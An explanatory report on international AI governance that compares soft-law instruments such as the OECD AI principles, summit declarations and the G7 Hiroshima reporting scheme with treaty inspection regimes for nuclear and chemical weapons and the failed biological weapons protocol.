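# International AI forums and the absence of binding inspection: the OECD principles, the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the UN bodies, and the case for a treaty body

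## What makes an international commitment binding and checkable

Since 2019 governments have agreed principles, declarations and advisory panels on artificial intelligence (AI) at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and at the United Nations. Companies have also made pledges. None of these texts gives an international inspector the right to enter a laboratory or data centre without the consent of the company or state concerned. Some nuclear and chemical treaties do give inspectors a right of that kind, so states can agree to one when they want to. A commitment can be legally binding without anyone being able to check it, and the reverse is also possible.

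Much of the argument is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model by adjusting a vast number of internal values while it processes text, images and other data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Rule-makers often use it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run, but it only loosely indicates how dangerous a model is. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. In a voluntary evaluation, the company can choose which version the testers see and for how long, and it can decline the next request. Some texts cover more than frontier AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as revised in 2023, defines an AI system as any machine-based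 system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes a spam filter.

### The legal forms

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), drafted by the International Law Commission, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whether it is called a treaty, a covenant or a protocol. A state consents by signing, if the text gives signature that effect, or by later ratifying, usually after approval at home. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse. For example, a state that had promised inspectors access to data centres could not cite a trade-secrets statute to refuse them.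 These duties bind only the state, so where a private company owns the laboratory, the government has to pass the obligation on through its own legislation.

States can also limit their obligations under a treaty or withdraw from it. A state may attach reservations, which exclude or modify provisions for that state alone, unless the treaty forbids them or they clash with its purpose. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) quotes a clause that most arms control agreements copy word for word from the 1963 nuclear test ban. It lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and leaves that judgment to the withdrawing party alone.

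The OECD can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not legally binding but express a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best. Its council adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019, although a Decision was available.

A summit declaration is a text that leaders or ministers adopt at a conference, and governments sometimes take care to keep such texts from being legally binding. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, specified that it was not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. The forest principles of 1992 have the words "Non-Legally Binding" in their title. Abbott and colleagues take this care as a sign that governments believe it matters whether a text is binding, but they admit that researchers had yet to show how much this changes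 behaviour.

A General Assembly resolution is a decision of the UN body in which every member state has one vote. The Assembly can create new UN bodies but has no formal power to legislate for states, though its declarations are often worded like laws. Some declarations later become the basis for binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was openly aspirational, but states later turned much of it into a binding covenant with its own modest system for monitoring compliance.

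A company pledge is even further from treaty law. The Vienna Convention covers agreements between states, so a company that promises a government to test its models has not made a treaty. The promise can have legal force only through another source, such as a contract or a national statute. Pledges, summit declarations, OECD recommendations and most Assembly resolutions addressed to states are all soft law, meaning written commitments that create no legal duty.

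### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a commitment is a treaty is a poor guide to how demanding it is, though the distinction is clear and may be enough for a judge. Abbott and colleagues instead propose three scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a party, so that others can judge its conduct under international law. Precision is the degree to which the rule specifies unambiguously what the party must do. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have authorized third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The scales vary independently, as some of their examples show.

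| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
| World Bank | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Group of Seven (G7) | Low | Low | Low |

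The five scholars concede that a plain "high" or "low" hides a lot of variation. For example, they describe the Helsinki text as only moderately precise.

Precision matters most for checking a promise. The least precise rules are so general that nobody can tell whether a party has complied. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, and a labour agreement attached to the North American trade pact required governments to provide for "high labor standards". Both duties are binding, but a breach of either would be very hard to prove. Abbott and colleagues say such vagueness is generally deliberate. An inspector with full access to a data centre could do little with a rule that AI must be "trustworthy" unless somebody had first defined a test for it.

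Vague wording can also give power to whoever interprets it, so a government wary of an international body may ask for more precision. At the conference that founded the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to limit what the court could decide for itself. *The Concept of International Delegation* concludes more generally that high precision can indicate both strong legalisation and weak delegation.

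The three scales don't show whether inspectors have a right of entry. The five scholars give the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union a low score on delegation because no third party ran them, yet under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles each side's inspectors visited the other's sites. Any description of an agreement should therefore list the right of entry separately. Guzman (2003) treats a formal treaty, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate tools that negotiators can adopt individually, each of which makes a breach more damaging to the state that commits it. Koremenos (2014) counts the absence of a whole element, such as provisions for punishment, as a form of informality.

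### Why states choose soft law

Governments often choose soft law on purpose. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five scholars, gave the standard account of why in a companion article in 2000. They use the term more broadly, for any arrangement that is weak on at least one of the three scales, but their reasons apply most strongly to texts that do not bind at all. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) set out those reasons and later additions to them in *Hard vs. Soft Law*.

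The most obvious advantage of soft law is speed. Negotiators bargain for longer over treaty wording because a tribunal might one day apply it, and the treaty may then need approval at home, for example from the United States Senate. A declaration avoids most of that. A government also gives up less sovereignty, meaning its freedom to act as it sees fit, which matters most in areas it regards as sensitive. Soft law also leaves room to learn where the facts are uncertain or change quickly, whereas a binding rule may lock in a mistake that is hard to amend. Finally, more parties can take part. A loose text can accommodate states in very different positions, and companies, regulators and campaign groups can use it directly, whereas a treaty is normally made by states for states.

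Defenders of soft law also argue that governments will promise more when they need not fear enforcement. That may be so, but if signatories can break an ambitious promise without penalty, other governments can infer little from it about what those signatories will do.

The argument for binding rules is that they make commitments more credible. A state that breaks a treaty damages its reputation more than one that breaks a non-binding pledge, and it sometimes faces penalties. Where a parliament has written the treaty into domestic law, people at home can also hold the government to it. Abbott and Snidal expect states to prefer hard law where cooperation brings large benefits and where cheating is both tempting and harmful to those who comply. With a fast-moving technology that has military uses, states have reason to want a loose text because the facts are uncertain, but also a strict one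 with verification because they fear a rival will cheat.

Supporters of a weak text often present it as a first step towards stronger rules, and sometimes it is. The ozone treaty of 1985 contained little more than general language, but two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise limits, and the parties afterwards built a procedure for dealing with members that did not comply. The whaling regime, however, stayed at much the same level of legalisation for decades, and international monetary rules became looser when governments gave up fixed exchange rates. Abbott and colleagues decline to predict any general direction. Shaffer and Pollack are more sceptical that weak texts lead to stronger ones. They argue that when powerful states disagree, governments take the issue to whichever forum suits them and promote new soft law to undermine rules they dislike, as the United States and the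 European Union did in their long dispute over genetically modified food. In such cases, a growing number of declarations may reflect disagreement rather than progress towards a treaty.

### From reports to penalties

"Oversight" can mean at least five different activities, and diplomatic texts do not always keep them apart.

Reporting is a written account of what has been done, usually by the people who did it or by a body that answers to them. The OECD's digital policy committee must report to the OECD's council on how governments are carrying out the AI recommendation, within five years of its latest revision and at least every ten years after that. Monitoring means somebody else follows a party's conduct over time, mostly through documents, as the WTO's Trade Policy Review Body does with members' trade policies. Verification is the whole process of establishing whether a party keeps its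 commitments. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this when it compares a state's accounts of its nuclear material with the agency's own measurements.

Inspection is the part of verification that happens on the premises or on the equipment itself. It is a visit or technical examination by outsiders whose right of access the inspected party has accepted in advance and cannot withdraw case by case. The inspectors who visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention have such a right. A visit by invitation is not an inspection in this sense, however thorough it is. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, despite its name, mainly hears complaints that the Bank has ignored its own policies.

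Enforcement means imposing consequences on a party that has broken a rule. Even the WTO, which has one of the strongest systems of dispute settlement, imposes no penalty directly; it authorises the winning state to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value. The UN Security Council can impose penalties itself, and those it imposed on Iraq for violations of international law included inspection and the destruction of weapons. Inspection of this kind differs greatly from a right of access that states grant one another in advance, and it depends on agreement among the Council's five veto-holding powers.

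### A binding treaty without inspectors

The *Paris Agreement*, which states adopted in 2015 under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), is a treaty that leaves much for each government to decide. Under Article 3, all parties are to undertake and communicate ambitious efforts in the form of "nationally determined contributions". Each government must set its own target and pursue measures aimed at meeting it, but the agreement does not fix the size of the emissions cut, and a state does not break the treaty merely by missing its target.

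This was deliberate. In an account for IIED (2021), a research institute on environment and development, a former co-chair of the talks calls these national contributions the bedrock of the agreement and traces them to a decision that he and his fellow co-chair proposed in Warsaw in 2013. Governments also report on their own emissions and progress, and experts review the reports under rules that require them to be non-intrusive and to respect national sovereignty. Nobody has the right to inspect a power station in person. A committee deals with governments' shortcomings, but its mandate does not allow it to punish them.

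Five questions bring out these differences, and they work equally well for a treaty, a declaration or a company's promise:

1. Whom does the commitment bind?
2. To what exactly?
3. Who checks?
4. Can the checker enter without fresh consent?
5. What follows a breach?

The Paris Agreement requires the states that joined it to prepare, report and pursue a climate target of their own choosing. Expert reviewers check compliance, mainly from documents, and cannot demand access to sites. If a state breaches its obligations, the consequence is a discussion with a committee.

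The second question needs care even when the wording is precise. Shaffer and Pollack use the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that conduct matches the rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. If companies promise to publish safety policies that they had already written, they will all comply without the promise having changed anything.

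Forums most often leave the fourth question unanswered, and a record of successful visits cannot answer it. Hosts may admit outsiders for years because they have nothing to hide, or because they want governments to think well of them. The real test comes when a host would prefer to refuse, which it can do under a voluntary scheme without breaking any rule. Under a treaty with inspection rights, the refusal is itself a breach, so other members can act on it before they know what was inside the building.

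## How nuclear and chemical treaties obtained inspectors, 1957 to 2001

Two international bodies send inspectors into civilian plants under treaty rights of this kind: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Governments widened the IAEA's access in stages over forty years, and the largest change came after a serious failure. Chemical inspections took seventeen years from the first working group to the first visit. Negotiations to create inspections for biological weapons failed in 2001.

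### Inspection in return for nuclear aid

In December 1953 the American president Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology and keep it out of military use. Governments agreed on the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) by October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the material they are checking. These powers apply only to projects that the agency assists and to activities that states ask it to cover, so a member that built a reactor without the agency's help and did not ask for inspection owed it no access. The agency's early agreements on these checks, which it calls safeguards, covered only specified facilities or materials, according to a later IAEA paper.

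The Statute also requires inspectors to report a breach to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, now made up of 35 states. The board calls on the offending state to correct the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can withdraw the agency's help and privileges but can impose no other penalties.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

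The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) turned safeguards from a condition of aid into a general duty. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft in 1965, and states began signing the treaty in July 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and obliges every other party to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Twelve of those other parties still had no safeguards agreement with the IAEA in December 2018, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

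Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed the one-sided duty in 1967, according to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. Their companies competed with American ones and feared that they alone would carry the burden of inspection. President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American nuclear plants too, except those with direct national security significance. The resulting agreement did not take effect until December 1980. All five nuclear-weapon states now have such arrangements, but on much easier terms than other members. The agency covers selected facilities and the state can withdraw material from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

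An IAEA committee then wrote the model for the agreements that the other states would sign, working from June 1970 to early 1971. The agency published the model as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agreements' aim is to detect in good time whether a state has diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from peaceful use, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

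The main method is bookkeeping. The state divides its plants into areas and records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. It reports the changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. From time to time it also measures what is physically there, which allows a simple calculation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

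Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, make their own measurements and obtain duplicates of samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, so they don't have to measure its contents again.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA's 2022 values, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies discusses in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. (Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share.)

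*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut these values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would leave about one kilogram for plutonium. Measurement error is a problem even with the present values. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, its books could be out by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without any theft, which is why the seals and cameras matter.

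INFCIRC/153 also protects the inspected state, which may reject individual inspectors. The state normally receives a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, although the agency may make some visits unannounced. Routine inspectors may enter only agreed "strategic points", and they may spend no more than a sixth of one inspector's working year on a reactor. The state can insist that inspectors read sensitive designs on its premises, and the agency must protect any commercial secrets it learns. The system does not cover uranium mines. A state may also remove material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine reactor.

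### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted safeguards, so inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991 the Security Council forced Iraq to admit inspectors to any site, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspectors had no right to enter. Iraq's nuclear accounts had shown almost none of this, because most of the programme used material and equipment that Iraq had never declared.

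INFCIRC/153 already allowed the agency to make "special inspections" where a state's information was inadequate. But the agency had to consult the state first and get its agreement to visit extra locations. If they disagreed, the board could call on the state to act without delay. Before 1991 the agency had never used this power to look for hidden plants.

From 1993 the IAEA's staff sorted possible reforms into those they could introduce under existing agreements and those that needed new consent from each state. The second group became the Additional Protocol, whose model text the board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there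 for another inspection. They may wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal undeclared enrichment.

The protocol provides for managed access, which lets the host shield unrelated secrets, such as a company's commercial information, as long as inspectors can still establish that nobody is hiding nuclear material. The protocol is optional, and by one IAEA count it was in force in 136 states, a little over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

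### North Korea and Iran

Samples that inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 did not match the country's first declaration and suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal again the following month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Under INFCIRC/153 a safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the NPT, so a government that leaves the treaty also ends the inspectors' right of entry. The board was still discussing North Korea in September 2026, when the EU (2026) addressed it. The inspectors had noticed the discrepancy ten years before the withdrawal, but other governments failed to agree on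 a response that worked.

Iran has stayed in the NPT but refuses inspectors access to its most important sites. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November (IAEA, 2025), but a second war began in February 2026. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China, which hold vetoes on the Council, voted against.

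The IAEA estimates that before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At that level it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran can say how much survives. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA concluded that it could not rule out diversion. Its inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports that at the end of November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand access to the attacked sites until it condemned the strikes. Iran's foreign ministry says the country still considers itself bound by the NPT but cannot follow every procedure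 as it would in normal times, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

INFCIRC/153 allows a state to limit access in "unusual circumstances", but the state must then promptly agree on arrangements that let the agency do its job. Seventeen months after the first strikes, Iran had not done so for the bombed sites. Treaty rights have put the refusal on record and led to a formal vote, but they have not got inspectors into those sites. The attacks also gave Iran a new argument for keeping inspectors out.

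### Chemical inspections and the right of challenge

Diplomats at the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at short notice with no right of refusal, which the Soviet Union rejected as a licence to spy. The Soviet Union accepted such inspections in 1987, and the Americans then began to worry about their own secret sites. The Conference on Disarmament's draft convention (1992) ran to more than 170 pages. States began signing the finished Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

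Like nuclear safeguards, the chemical weapons system starts with declarations. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, members must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946, and civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. The convention sorts the main chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 includes ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 includes bulk products such as phosgene, a First World War gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

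OPCW inspectors check these declarations on site. They give a Schedule 2 plant 48 hours' notice and may stay up to 96 hours. They give a Schedule 3 plant 120 hours' notice and may stay no more than a day. Independent laboratories can analyse samples if they keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains.

Iraq had shown what can happen when inspectors see only declared sites. Article IX of the convention therefore adds the challenge inspection, an inspection at short notice of a suspected site at another member's request. It follows a strict timetable:

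1. A member names the site and its concern to the OPCW's director general and Executive Council. The accused state has no right to refuse.
2. The council, which has 41 members, has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.
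3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.
4. Within 36 hours of that arrival the host must bring the team to the edge of the site. The two sides may argue about its exact boundary, but the host must provide access inside the requested boundary within 108 hours.
5. The inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

The voting rule favours inspectors because an accused government can stop an inspection only if 31 states vote against it within 12 hours. If each request needed majority approval, the government could block it by persuading enough friendly states to abstain.

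The delay of up to four and a half days is a concession to the host, and critics said it would give a cheat time to clean up. Defenders replied that traces of chemical agents are hard to remove completely, and that the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival. Once the inspectors are inside, managed access lets staff put away unrelated papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Staff can also ask for sample tests that show only whether a scheduled chemical is present. Inspectors may pick a share of the buildings at random instead of seeing them all. A host that denies full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in another way.

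No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The most obvious occasion was in Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. A week after an attack in the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. But a government that requests one may have to reveal intelligence and may face a challenge in return. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have cleared it. The power to request inspections may still deter cheats, though nobody can measure that. Some officials and analysts have warned that it will lose credibility if it stays unused.

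The United States has also weakened the right to inspect on its own territory. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception.

Routine inspections have a better record. OPCW inspectors carried out more than 5,000 of them in the organisation's first seventeen years, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last remaining chemical weapons stockpile declared by a member.

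### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union joined and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators began work on a verification protocol in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 their Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It required declarations from certain laboratories and vaccine plants, visits to a random selection of them, and investigations when a member suspected a breach.

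On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support the draft protocol and that no redrafting would fix it. He argued that the protocol would put business and defence secrets at risk without making it much easier to catch cheats. The group that had negotiated it never met again.

The objection about secrets came largely from drug and biotechnology companies, whose most valuable property may be a particular strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows. An inspector could carry away a sample on a swab. The Pentagon had similar concerns about its research on defences against germ weapons. Supporters, including European allies of the United States, pointed to trial visits in which companies had protected such information with managed access. The chemical industry was already subject to a comparable inspection system, which it had helped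 to design.

The objection about detection was harder to answer. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a plant can sterilise it within hours. Measuring stocks is of little use because microbes multiply, and a vial too small to notice can grow into enough for a weapon within days or weeks. A clean report might therefore give false comfort. Supporters replied that the protocol did not need to catch every cheat. A government with a secret programme would have to keep up a consistent cover story for each declared site through repeated visits, which would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Some added that Washington had helped to water down the text that it then called too weak. These are fair points, but the strength of the deterrent was unknown, and supporters never offered a measure comparable to the IAEA's tables of kilograms.

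### What made inspection possible

Inspections worked best when inspectors had something they could measure. Nuclear material is hard to make and can be measured in kilograms. Scheduled chemicals are easier to make, but inspectors can test for them, and a plant that produces them by the tonne is difficult to disguise. Proposals to copy the IAEA for AI need to identify something comparable for inspectors to measure.

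An inspection system can cover thousands of sites without visiting each one every year. The IAEA covers some 1,300 facilities and other locations. The chemical industry has about 5,000 plants open to inspection, and the OPCW visited about 240 of them a year before the pandemic, so the average plant could expect an inspection about once every twenty years. Declaration thresholds and partly random selection kept the task manageable. Negotiators on biological weapons planned to use similar methods, and found it harder to decide what inspectors should look for inside laboratories than to deal with the number of laboratories.

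Reciprocity helped, but states have also accepted unequal terms. The chemical convention applies the same rules to every member, including those with the largest arsenals. The NPT does not, but it still obtained inspectors because both superpowers wanted to stop other states getting the bomb and offered them civilian technology in return. Managed access made inspection under the chemical convention tolerable to companies and armies. The failed biological protocol also included managed access, so that provision is not enough by itself.

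| Instrument | Negotiation | Time to an agreed text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 1953–1956 | Nearly 3 years | 1957 |
| NPT | 1965–1968 | 3 years | 1970 |
| INFCIRC/153 | 1970–1971 | Under 1 year | State by state |
| Additional Protocol | 1993–1997 | About 4 years | State by state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–1992 | About 12 years | 1997 |
| Biological weapons protocol | 1995–2001 | No agreement after more than 6 years | Never |

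INFCIRC/153 was quick to negotiate because states had already made the hardest decision in the NPT, which required them to accept safeguards and gave them deadlines for concluding the agreements. The committee only had to settle where inspectors could go, how often and with how much warning.

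## The OECD AI principles and the G7 reporting scheme, 2019 to 2026

The OECD produced its AI principles in one year, while the chemical weapons treaty took about twelve years to negotiate. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and in May 2019 the OECD council adopted a Recommendation based on their work. A Recommendation under Article 5(b) of the OECD's founding convention is not binding, so no member had to change its laws or accept outside inspection. This probably explains much of the speed.

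### Ten principles and their reach

The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI systems. AI should benefit people and the planet. It should respect human rights, the rule of law and democratic values. Operators should disclose enough about how it works for people to understand and challenge its output. Systems should be robust, secure and safe, and the people responsible for them should be accountable. The second half recommends that governments invest in research, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adopt policies that work across borders, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

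Few governments would object to any of this. *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's guide to AI rules, counted 46 governments that had adhered to the Recommendation by July 2021, including some outside the OECD. By May 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the European Union.

The council revised the text that month, after a committee report on its first five years. The revised version adds that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. It also covers misinformation, environmental sustainability and uses that a system's makers did not intend. The report had concluded that governments were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained "fully relevant". A working party of delegates from those governments had prepared the report, so the adherents were in effect assessing themselves.

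The principles spread beyond the OECD in June 2019, when the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text. China has therefore endorsed much of the same language as the United States, though welcoming principles at a summit commits a government to even less than adhering to an OECD Recommendation.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a more tangible effect. The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it in laws, rules or guidance. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, both from 2024, repeat it almost word for word. A shared definition means companies don't have to work out separately in each jurisdiction whether a rule applies to them. But this one covers even spam filters, so an inspection treaty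 would need a much narrower category.

In February 2020 the OECD also opened OECD.AI, a website with a database of national AI policies that governments can update themselves. It has since added an index of countries' progress in carrying out the Recommendation. These tools make it easier to find out which policies a government has adopted, but those policies may not have changed what happens inside companies.

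The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news reports of harm involving AI, and of events that could plausibly have led to harm. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* gives Cormann's figures for the monthly average, which rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Journalists were also paying far more attention to AI by then, so the underlying rate may have grown more slowly. In early 2025 the OECD released a common format for incident reports, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as a step towards standardised reporting worldwide. The format can make reports from different countries comparable, but it does not require anyone to file one.

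A monitor that relies on the press also misses whatever companies keep to themselves. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by a research centre on AI governance, points out that the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents only because researchers, government evaluators or the companies involved chose to disclose them. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools.)

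### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and began a separate process for only the most advanced AI systems. By the end of the year they had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing these systems. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks before and after release, publishing what systems can and cannot do, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

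In March 2024 G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, promised to develop a way to monitor whether companies applied the code, and they asked the OECD for help. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). It opened the finished reporting framework in February 2025.

According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), organisations using the first version answered 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects including risk assessment, information security, incident management and investment in safety research. Each organisation chose whether to write about one model or the whole company, and how much detail to give. To be eligible, an organisation had to be based in a country that had adhered to the OECD Recommendation, or that belonged to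 the OECD or a related partnership on AI, so Chinese developers were excluded.

The OECD published 25 reports under the G7 scheme in 2025. The filers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a Korean preparatory school. Meta and xAI, two of the larger American developers, did not file. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade magazine Alliancy, called the first year's total modest for a project backed by the G7.

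*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, OECD, September 2025) analysed the first 20 reports. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology companies described more advanced evaluations and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical marks. Several said that writing the report had improved communication between their legal, technical and executive teams, which is useful even if no outsider reads it.

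The OECD (2025) said in announcing the analysis that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports cannot support a claim that strong, because they contain only what companies said about themselves. The OECD states on the page where it publishes the reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their content. It adds that recognition under the scheme does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the code.

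Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports from outside the OECD, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Many organisations did not distinguish safeguards they already used from ones they were planning or testing. Organisations described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but seldom gave error rates or other results that would let a reader judge whether it had worked. Some of the best-resourced developers mostly linked to documents they had already published, which they can alter later. The questions contributed to these problems, since many in effect asked whether an organisation did something, and a company could answer yes without saying how.

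Bogen and colleagues suggested that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, when, and with what findings. That would help readers decide what to trust. Participants firmly opposed the idea of ranking the reports. They argued that a company that admitted a weakness might score below one that concealed it. This worry is reasonable when nobody verifies the reports, but it would be much weaker if somebody checked the answers, because concealment would be riskier.

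### The scheme in 2026

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting scheme, which combines tick boxes with written answers. It covers AI agents and asks different questions of model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. The OECD (2026) presented it mainly as a way to bring in small and medium-sized companies. More than 50 organisations had promised to file a report, and the OECD (2026) published their names on 29 May.

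By 30 November the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026, only about 20 of them from organisations on the list of pledges. Anthropic reported without having pledged, while Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, had pledged but not yet reported. At least 15 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The OECD first set a deadline of 1 September for reports to be included in its next full analysis, then moved it to 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

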